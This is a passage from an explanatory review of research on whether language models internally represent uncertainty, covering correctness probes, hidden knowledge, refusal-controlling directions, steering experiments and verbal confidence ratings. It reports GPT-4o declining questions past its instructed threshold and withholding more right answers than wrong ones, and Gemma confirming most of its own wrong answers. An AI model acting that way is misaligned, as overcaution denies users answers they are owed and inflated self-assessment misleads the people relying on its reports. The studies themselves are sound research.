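The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the average of

$$L = -\bigl[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the label. An estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. If 70% of the answers with similar activations are right, the average cost is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A probe's estimates therefore tend to be calibrated on questions like the ones in its training set. This comes from how researchers fit the probe, so good calibration alone says little about the model.

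Labels can also be graded, as in the P(IK) of Kadavath and colleagues. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a version that uses the last layer's activations at the end of the question to predict the share of right answers in 32 attempts. They left the network unchanged instead of training all of it, so their version better tests what the activations already contain.

A model has thousands of activations at each position, so a regression probe can easily find patterns that hold only by chance in its training data. Testing the probe on new questions guards against this. Another check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. When Sarfati and colleagues did this, the probes performed close to chance.

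### Where in the answer the signal sits

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth signal without labels by searching for a direction in the activations that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Other features of a text can satisfy the same condition, so the direction may not represent truth. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on activations from models reading statements labeled true or false. It classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the model. The researchers, not the model, supplied most of these statements, so the result is mainly about recognizing falsehoods in a text. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found that activations in LLaMA models also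 differed between genuine and fabricated answers.

Orgad and colleagues asked where in an answer the signal is strongest. They tested base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets and let the models answer in full sentences. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Where a simple text search couldn't find the words that determine correctness, a second language model located them. The table gives the AUROC of probes on the post-trained Mistral model at three positions.

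| Position of the activations | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Pronouns (WinoBias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| End of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probes usually worked best on middle and later layers. The signal was already fairly strong at the end of the question, weakened as the response began, and peaked at the exact answer. A probe that reads only the end of a response can therefore miss much of the signal. This may partly explain why the classifier Farquhar and colleagues trained on final activations did worse than semantic entropy.

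Longer answers mix true and invented claims, so a single label for the whole response isn't much use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) labeled individual names, dates and citations with the help of web searches. Their best classifier for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. However, they trained their best classifiers together with small additions inside the network, so this score is not purely a measure of what the original activations contain.

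### Forecasts with better calibrated probes

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether probes could improve forecasts of news events. They work at Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, and Eternis, which developed the study's main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, by further training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model read summaries of news articles, reasoned in writing, and then gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. Goodfire's AI agent platform, Silico, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the human authors reviewed and edited the designs, code and findings. Independent replication would be valuable because the main model and the research platform both belong to the companies behind the study.

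The main test used 302 questions with ten forecasts each. The probe read activations from layer 21, combined over the prompt and the written reasoning. It was trained on a separate set of tens of thousands of questions with known outcomes. Its expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of around 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, and those at around 0.75 only 44%.

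However, the model's stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.758 compared with 0.756. Many of the stated probabilities were too high, but a correction fitted on past forecasts might have closed much of the calibration gap, for example by lowering 0.93 to 0.70. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". For this model, the failure seems to be mostly in the scale of the stated probabilities, because the information needed to rank forecasts did reach them.

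Two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, provide better support for premise 2. Sarfati and colleagues left both models unchanged and trained only the probes.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

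The GLM models sometimes wrote a draft answer or probability in their reasoning, which the probe could detect. When Sarfati and colleagues removed these cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

Sarfati and colleagues compared calibration more fairly on mathematics by also correcting the stated confidence. They trained probes on one set of problems and tested them on harder competition problems. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. But the probe's probabilities were slightly less well calibrated than the corrected stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.143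 compared with 0.125.

### Difficult questions and wrong answers

A probe could achieve a good AUROC just by detecting hard questions. The forecasting results partly support this objection. Probes that read only the prompt, before Eternis-Forecaster 8B began to reason, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten forecasts on a question share the same prompt, so such a probe can't separate the right forecasts from the wrong ones. It can only predict which questions the model is likely to get right.

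Comparing different answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be right. On trivia questions, the post-trained Mistral model's accuracy was 71% with the probe, 67% with the most frequent answer, and 63% with the model's default answer, which always takes the most probable next token. On mathematics, accuracy was 70% with the probe and 57% with the most frequent answer. A probe that detected only difficulty or topic could not distinguish between answers to the same question.

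In one case, the model had to name the town in southeast Wales that became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, only once, but the probe selected Blaenavon. On trivia questions like this, where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe selected a right answer 53% of the time.

That figure overstates the method's benefit, because a researcher can only identify this group by knowing the right answers. Choosing the most frequent answer scores zero in the group by definition. In another group, where the most frequent answer was nearly always right, the probe reduced accuracy from 99% to 89%. Across all trivia questions, the probe beat the most frequent answer by four percentage points for the post-trained Mistral model. For the base version, it did slightly worse, at 62% compared with 65%.

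Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed this kind of comparison into a definition of hidden knowledge. For a question $q$, they take every pair of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and measure how often a score $S$ puts the right one higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

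$\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 when the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a score that orders five of them correctly has a $K_q$ of 0.83. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations has a clearly higher average $K_q$ than any score based on its token probabilities.

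Gekhman and colleagues tested this on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe ranked the answers better than any of the three token-probability scores they tried. The gap, which indicates hidden knowledge, averaged 40% in relative terms and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

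In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. A method that picks the best of the sampled answers can't use such knowledge, because the right answer isn't among them. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the default answer. Accuracy could have improved by another 40% if the model had produced the right answers that the probe ranked first.

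These comparisons go beyond what premise 2 requires. Information that identifies the right answer is more useful than a warning that the current answer may be wrong. But a model can have the warning without that information, and then it should express doubt or decline to answer.

To address the difficulty problem, Teplica and colleagues investigated where in the network the signal comes from. In one experiment, they asked "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and replaced the vectors for the name with zeros. They then restored the original activations at one location at a time. A location helps produce the answer if restoring it brings back the right answer, and it helps produce the signal if restoring it brings back the probe's confidence. Across eight models and five datasets, this experiment and others that removed parts of the network suggested that largely the same locations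 help produce both the answer and the signal.

This is consistent with the signal arising while the model retrieves the fact, although a detector of familiar names could depend on many of the same activations. The restoration experiment also left out the questions where a warning would be most useful, those the model answered confidently but wrongly, because the model had given no right answer to restore.

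### Information supplied by the labels

Because a probe learns from answers labeled right or wrong, it may pick up patterns in the errors that the model itself cannot use. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess. But they still trained their probe on about 2,000 labeled questions, while the token-probability scores involved no training, and this difference may account for part of the 40% gap.

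Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled it as high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations of a single run. The labels therefore reflect how much the model's own answers vary, not whether they are correct.

Kossen and colleagues used probes on activations at the last token of the question to predict, before the model began its answer, whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Their success suggests that the network represents the uncertainty during a single run, which Farquhar and colleagues' comparison of ten answers couldn't show. Across five models and four sets of questions, the probes also predicted errors, though less well than sampling ten answers did.

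Training a probe without correctness labels has a drawback. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the probe's training data label that answer as certain. A probe trained on correctness can learn from examples of such errors. Kossen and colleagues' method gives cleaner evidence that a signal belongs to the model, but it is less suited to catching mistakes the model makes consistently.

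### Other datasets and token probabilities

If activations contained a general signal of being wrong, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in mathematics. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the answer's tokens. The probes transferred better between datasets that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

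Even these results somewhat overstate how well the probes perform. Orgad and colleagues counted a probe as successful if it consistently ranked answers in the wrong order, so an AUROC of 0.30 became 0.70. Reversing the order makes sense when looking for related information in the activations, but someone using the probe on a new kind of question wouldn't know to do it.

Kossen and colleagues report that their semantic entropy probes transferred better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts. Calibration can also worsen on new material. The probe for Eternis-Forecaster 8B had an ECE of 0.044 on its main test but 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera, which was still better than the 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

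Probes also need to outperform token probabilities, which take less computation to use. Orgad and colleagues computed twelve scores from the token probabilities or the raw numbers that the network converts into them, taking the mean, minimum or maximum over the tokens. The table uses AUROC to compare the best of these twelve with a probe at the last token of the exact answer.

| Model | Trivia, tokens | Trivia, probe | Pronouns, tokens | Pronouns, probe | Mathematics, tokens | Mathematics, probe |
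|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

On trivia, the probe had no advantage over the token scores in the base models. It did in the post-trained models, because the token scores' AUROC was lower while the probe's hardly differed. This is roughly what premise 4 predicts, if post-training weakens the link between an existing signal and the model's outputs. But the base and post-trained versions had different prompts and gave different answers, so the comparison isn't a controlled test. On mathematics, Llama's token scores were better after post-training, the opposite of the trivia result.

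The largest gaps are on WinoBias, where the probe's AUROC of 0.92 could reflect a recognizable cause of mistakes rather than uncertainty about the answer. In this test, the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Models often choose the person whose profession fits a gender stereotype, so a probe could predict many errors by detecting when the model's choice fits the stereotype but the sentence doesn't.

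### Errors without doubt

Models may make some errors without any internal uncertainty for a probe to detect. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict how a model's answers to a question would vary over 30 attempts. On trivia, the probes detected questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. For questions where the model repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Activations during a repeated error were apparently much harder to distinguish from those during other answers.

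Repeated errors were easier to detect on WinoBias, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. This may be because stereotypes cause many of them, which would give the errors a common pattern that a probe can learn. Unrelated false beliefs about towns, films and battles have no such pattern.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong, with high certainty, after small changes to the prompt. These errors therefore weren't simply due to missing knowledge. The study measured certainty with token probabilities and semantic entropy, so it shows that these measures can miss errors, but it doesn't rule out a signal in the activations.

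Activations may not signal an error when the model learned the falsehood in training. If the training data repeatedly stated that Sydney is Australia's capital, the network may process this claim in the same way as a true one, and connecting the activations to the words would then not help. A probe might still flag the answer if its labeled examples included similar misconceptions, but the warning would come from the labels rather than from an error signal in the network.

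A forecasting model's apparent doubt can help predict whether its answer is right, but the model can still often be wrong when it shows little doubt. Sarfati and colleagues measured how widely Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger version of their main model, spread probability over possible answers before it began to reason. The model was right about 56% of the time in the third of questions with the least spread, and 13% of the time in the third with the most.

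### When the signal is the model's own uncertainty

A signal that predicts errors isn't necessarily the model's own uncertainty. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote these for beliefs about the world, but with some changes, the criteria also apply to a model's confidence in its own answers.

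**Accuracy.** The signal should generally be right about subjects the model has information about. For a confidence signal, answers with higher values should be right more often. Correctness probes usually meet this condition on questions similar to those they were trained on. The signal can still miss some falsehoods, since even a genuine belief can be mistaken.

A probe's probabilities should be coherent, meaning that they fit together logically. If a probe gives Caerleon a 70% chance of being the right town, it shouldn't also give Blaenavon 70%, because only one of them can be right. Likewise, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to one. Burns and colleagues built this requirement into their search, but researchers who fit a probe to right and wrong answers usually don't. A probe can rank answers well without its probabilities being coherent, and the results above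 offer little evidence on whether they are.

If a model has a single sense of uncertainty, the same representation should work across subjects. The main evidence against this is the transfer results of Orgad and colleagues, who interpret their findings as several skill-specific signals. A weaker claim could still be true, for example that a model has one signal for recalling facts and another for common-sense reasoning. Connecting one of these to the words "I don't know" might then improve answers about history and do nothing for arithmetic.

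**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. This criterion is the hardest to apply to hidden uncertainty because, under premise 3, the model doesn't put its uncertainty into words. The signal could still affect other behavior, such as which answer the model chooses or whether it declines to answer. Even an accurate probe can't show this, because it only reads activations. Testing for use requires changing the signal and observing whether the model's behavior changes.

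## Whether the model acts on the signal when it answers or declines

Probes only read activations, so testing premise 3, the claim that the model's uncertainty signal doesn't reach its words, requires experiments that change the activations. Abstention is convenient to study because the model either answers or declines.

### What interventions add to probes

If steering a model along a direction makes it decline more often, that direction can influence whether the model answers. It may still have no effect in ordinary use, especially if the researcher adds far more of it than the model ever produces on its own.

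Ablation removes part of a model's computation, for example by fixing a neuron at its average value. If the model then declines less often, it had been relying on that part. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model answers a question about the basketball player LeBron James but declines the same question about an invented player. A researcher can copy the activations at one layer and position from the James run into the other run and measure how far the output moves. If $x$ is the gap in score between two possible next tokens, the share of the effect that this location restores is

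$$\frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{invented}}}{x_{\text{James}} - x_{\text{invented}}}$$

A value of 1 means that copying this one location fully restored the gap. The copied numbers come from a real run, so patching is less likely than heavy steering to put the network in a state it never reaches. Teplica and colleagues similarly replaced a name's activations with zeros and then restored them.

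### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something close to the neuron that Karpathy imagined. They had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

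$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b$$

Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given text, and a direction $d_j$ often corresponds to something a person can recognize. For each direction, the researchers calculated the share of known names on which it was active, then subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. They looked for directions that scored well on all four kinds of name and found the best ones in the middle layers. One is active on known names such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another is active on unknown names such as "Wilson Brown" (a made-up player) and "Turquoise Submarine".

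Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect refusals by putting 100 questions about unknown names to the post-trained Gemma 2 2B. The model declined almost every question when they added the unknown-name direction to its activations. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so their size might partly explain the near-total refusal.

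An ablation provides better evidence. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the researchers changed every weight matrix that could write to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d\,d^{\top}$$

After that, the network could no longer produce any activation along $d$. Refusals fell sharply, so the model had been using this direction to decline. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the assistant. Google's post-training for Gemma 2 included examples that encouraged the model to decline. Karpathy's evidence did not show whether such examples build a new detector of unfamiliar names or connect an existing one to refusal. Here, post-training seems to have connected a detector that the base model already had.

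The detector also affects how the model recalls facts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and some of them collect facts from the last token of a name. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. But when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the direction changed this only slightly. So a signal can control refusals but have little effect on what the model says about its own knowledge.

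*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore declines unless something looks familiar, and it doesn't need to detect its own ignorance to do so.

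This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. Their account explains how a model can decline questions about Orson Kovats and still invent facts about well-known people, but it is an approximation because they traced the circuit through a more interpretable replacement for parts of the network.

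Catching such inventions would require a signal about the particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one by comparing right and wrong answers to questions the model had not declined. In Gemma 2B, the best direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary web text, it was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "not disclosed", which suggests that it represents a general concept of missing information. But the AUROC shows only that the direction predicts errors, not that the model acts on it, and the model had still answered every question it got wrong in this test.

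### Neurons that flatten the token probabilities

Uncertainty can also change the token probabilities without changing which token is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, studies "entropy neurons", which have this effect. They are in the last layer, just before the network turns its final vector into one score per token.

That conversion first normalizes the vector, dividing it by its own spread, and then uses a matrix to map the result to the scores. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 768 dimensions, but the matrix maps about a dozen directions almost to zero. Entropy neurons add to the vector almost entirely along these directions. This makes the vector larger without favoring any token, so normalization divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink together. Like raising the temperature, this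 flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation. They fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error, then repeated the test while holding the divisor in the normalization step constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of ablating six entropy neurons, which shows that these neurons act largely through the normalization step. They also found similar neurons in several other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

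In one experiment, GPT-2 Small read the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. The model predicts repeated text very confidently. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large penalties when the model was confidently wrong.

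Flattening the token probabilities is a form of hedging, but a reader wouldn't see it. A program that always picks the most likely token will produce the same text either way, and one that samples will sometimes produce a different answer, stated just as firmly. These neurons also respond to uncertainty about the next token, which may have nothing to do with facts. They show that internal uncertainty can reach the token probabilities, and why that alone doesn't make the model write "I don't know".

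### An experiment with an option to decline

Neither the name detectors nor the entropy neurons show whether a model declines because it has low confidence in a specific answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a four-phase experiment at Google DeepMind that addresses this. The experiment uses short factual questions with four options. One question asks who received an engineering award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate".

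In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o gave its chosen option and calibrated it with a temperature fitted on other questions. This measured the model's confidence before it could decline.

Phase 2 added a fifth option for declining. The prompt told the model to be careful because some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. The researchers modeled the probability of declining as

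$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty})$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability, and difficulty comes from GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model declines half the time. The study puts it at about 77% for GPT-4o. The coefficients in its supplement for a regression on confidence alone imply 56%, so the exact figure depends heavily on the choice of regression.

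Confidence had a standardized effect on declining roughly ten times that of difficulty, of how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text, or of any single measure of the question's wording and topic. GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to have been reacting only to questions that looked hard. Still, the regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106 (0 means that a predictor is no help), so much of the variation in declining remained unexplained.

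A model can act on its confidence and still decline many questions it would have answered correctly. Compared with phase 1, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

Phase 3 steered Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations are open to researchers. The researchers built a confidence vector from one set of questions, then added it or its opposite to the model's activations on 500 others. The model declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. These two pushes were 6% of the size of the activations, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used.

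In phase 4, the prompt gave a threshold $T$, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The model had to judge its confidence silently, answer if it was more than $T$% sure, and otherwise choose the option to decline. GPT-4o declined more often as $T$ rose and less often when its phase 1 confidence was higher, and the two effects were about equally strong. It was also overcautious. When its confidence was 80%, it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

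### What the steering vector contains

The causal claim rests mainly on phase 3, and the way the researchers built the vector complicates it. They ranked questions by a margin,

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{decline}}$$

where $C_i$ is the model's confidence in option $i$ and $C_{\text{decline}}$ is its confidence in the option to decline. The vector is the difference between the average activations for 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one. The activations came from phase 2, when the model could already decline. So the vector may partly represent a tendency to decline, and adding or subtracting that would change the number of refusals whether or not confidence causes them.

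Two features of the design reduce this concern. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector doesn't simply contrast answers with refusals. The groups also differed more in confidence in the best answer (0.64 and 0.29) than in confidence in declining (0.12 and 0.27). The researchers chose phase 2 activations because they wanted the representation that the model uses while deciding. That is a reasonable way to find an effective vector, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

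They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. It attributed 67% of the effect of steering to a shift in confidence from declining towards the four answers, and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But this shift is the change in $m$. The model always gave its most probable option, so it declined whenever $m$ fell below zero. The intermediate variable is therefore almost the same as the outcome, and the 67% is little evidence of whether confidence in the answer causes the decision.

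Steering appears to have changed how often Gemma answered more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions when steered towards low confidence, with 59.2% accuracy, and 93% when steered towards high confidence, with 53.7% accuracy. About half of the additional answers were therefore right, so the questions it declined when steered towards low confidence were only a little harder for it than the ones it answered.

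Further probing weakens the idea that Gemma declines because it has hidden knowledge of its errors. The researchers trained a probe to predict correctness from phase 1 activations just before the answer. Its best AUROC was 0.59, no better than that of the corrected token probabilities. After accounting for Gemma's confidence, measured by token probabilities and by ratings in words, the probe's output didn't predict declining. Something else in the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the same adjustment, but the researchers didn't identify what it was.

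The phase 3 vector seems to control the choice between answering and declining, and it probably represents confidence in part. To test whether confidence itself drives that choice, researchers could build the vector from phase 1, when the model had no option to decline, and see whether it still changes how often the model declines in phase 2.

### Judging an answer after giving it

A model can also use internal information about an error after it has answered. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, much of the same team (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let the model answer again. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

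Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates two causes of such results. If $H$ is the share of right answers that the model confirms and $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it confirms, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, $c$, measures its bias, and a negative value means a bias towards "yes". Gemma had a $d'$ of 1.67 and a $c$ of −1.34.

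With the same sensitivity and no bias, Gemma would have caught about 80% of its errors instead of 32%, without any better information about them. However, it would also have rejected about 20% of its right answers, ten times as many as it did. Out of 1,000 answers, of which about 755 were right, it would have misjudged around 200 instead of around 182. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much more harm an unnoticed error does than a rejected right answer.

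The researchers also trained probes on the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the instruction to check it came. Among wrong answers, these probes predicted whether Gemma would flag the error with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the analysis. Token probabilities scored 0.481, which is no better than guessing, and stated confidence scored 0.737. The probes predicted the model's verdict, so their high scores don't mean they could detect errors equally well.

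Patching provides causal support. After Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break recovered the model's ability to detect errors. Ablation suggested that the last token of the answer carried some of the same signal. In this setting, the model reported a possible error only when asked, after it had already given its first answer without a warning.

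Gemma often failed to fix errors it had noticed. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about 28% to 40% of the changed answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The paper also claims that the activations encode whether the model can correct a particular error. The evidence is an AUROC of 0.614, which is higher than the AUROC from the model's outputs but too low to rely on.

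### A signal without a policy

Gemma's bias when checking its answers and GPT-4o's caution in phase 4 both concern how a model uses its confidence. Cognitive scientists use the term "policy" for the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Two models with equally good signals can decline very different numbers of questions if their policies differ. The table compares the four models in the four-phase experiment.

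| Model | Questions declined in phase 2 | Confidence at which it declined half the time | With 80% confidence, the instructed threshold at which it declined half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |

A model that followed the phase 4 instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column. DeepSeek came close, while the other three were too cautious at this level of confidence. When given no explicit threshold, Gemma was the least cautious of the four and still answered when its confidence was well below 50%.

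The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in phase 2. The finding that confidence predicts declining therefore applies to models that decline reasonably often. Llama still seems to have a useful signal, since its P(True) had the lowest calibration error of the six assistants in the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The questions were different, but the two results together suggest that Llama lacked a policy for declining more than it lacked information.

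The same separation between confidence and decision appears within one model, Gemma, when the prompt is reworded. With the phase 4 prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%. The questions and the network were the same, so rewording the prompt was enough to connect confidence to the decision. Because the main test used the most effective of the 20 paraphrases, its result shows what Gemma can do under favorable conditions, not what a user should expect.

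In models already trained to decline, some internal uncertainty signals affect whether the model answers, so "not wired up" is too strong as a general description. Removing the unknown-name direction from Gemma 2 2B made it decline less, which shows that the direction affects refusals. There is weaker evidence that confidence in particular answers also affects them. However, these signals can detect only some errors. The name detectors miss invented facts about familiar people, and GPT-4o's confidence led it to withhold more right answers than wrong ones.

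The multiple-choice experiments also made declining unusually easy, because they offered it as a numbered option and their prompts either recommended caution or stated a threshold. Most chatbot users do neither. A policy for declining that works under those conditions may not work in an ordinary conversation, where the model has to interrupt a fluent answer and express doubt in its own words.

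## How a stated confidence is computed, and where it departs from the internal signal

A model only has to choose between two outcomes when it declines a question, but to state its confidence it has to produce a particular number or phrase. That number or phrase may not depend on anything the network has computed about the answer. In the strongest version of premise 3 (the claim that the internal signal doesn't reach the model's words), the model would write "95%" because high ratings are common, regardless of its activations.

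In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) compare two accounts of how Gemma 3 27B produces a confidence rating. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. In the just-in-time account, the model assesses its answer only when a prompt asks for a rating. In the second, which they call cached retrieval, the model assesses the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in the activations at a nearby token, and retrieves it if a prompt then asks for a rating.

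The prompt contains a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, and a line break, then instructions that list ten possible ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with "Confidence:", and Gemma then writes its rating. A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating. If those activations influence the rating, the network must have begun assessing the answer before the request.

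However, the prompt opens with a statement that an answer the model gave earlier will follow. Ordinary conversations don't include such a line, and it might itself lead the network to assess the answer. The experiments can therefore show that Gemma assesses the answer before the request, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question.

### Following the rating through the network

The researchers first used steering. They took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated highest and 25 that it had rated lowest, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. They then added this difference, or its opposite, at one position and one layer at a time. At the line break, this strongly raised or lowered the rating, and the effect was largest at layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. At the final colon, the effect was largest at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect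 at the token right after the line break, or at the colon before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities of the answer's first token.

The researchers used patching to test whether the activations at the line break were enough to restore a lost confidence rating. They first replaced the input vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was and made high ratings fall to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break at layer 25 then recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. Most of the rating must therefore also depend on other positions or layers, although the damaged answer was still affecting the rest of the network during this test.

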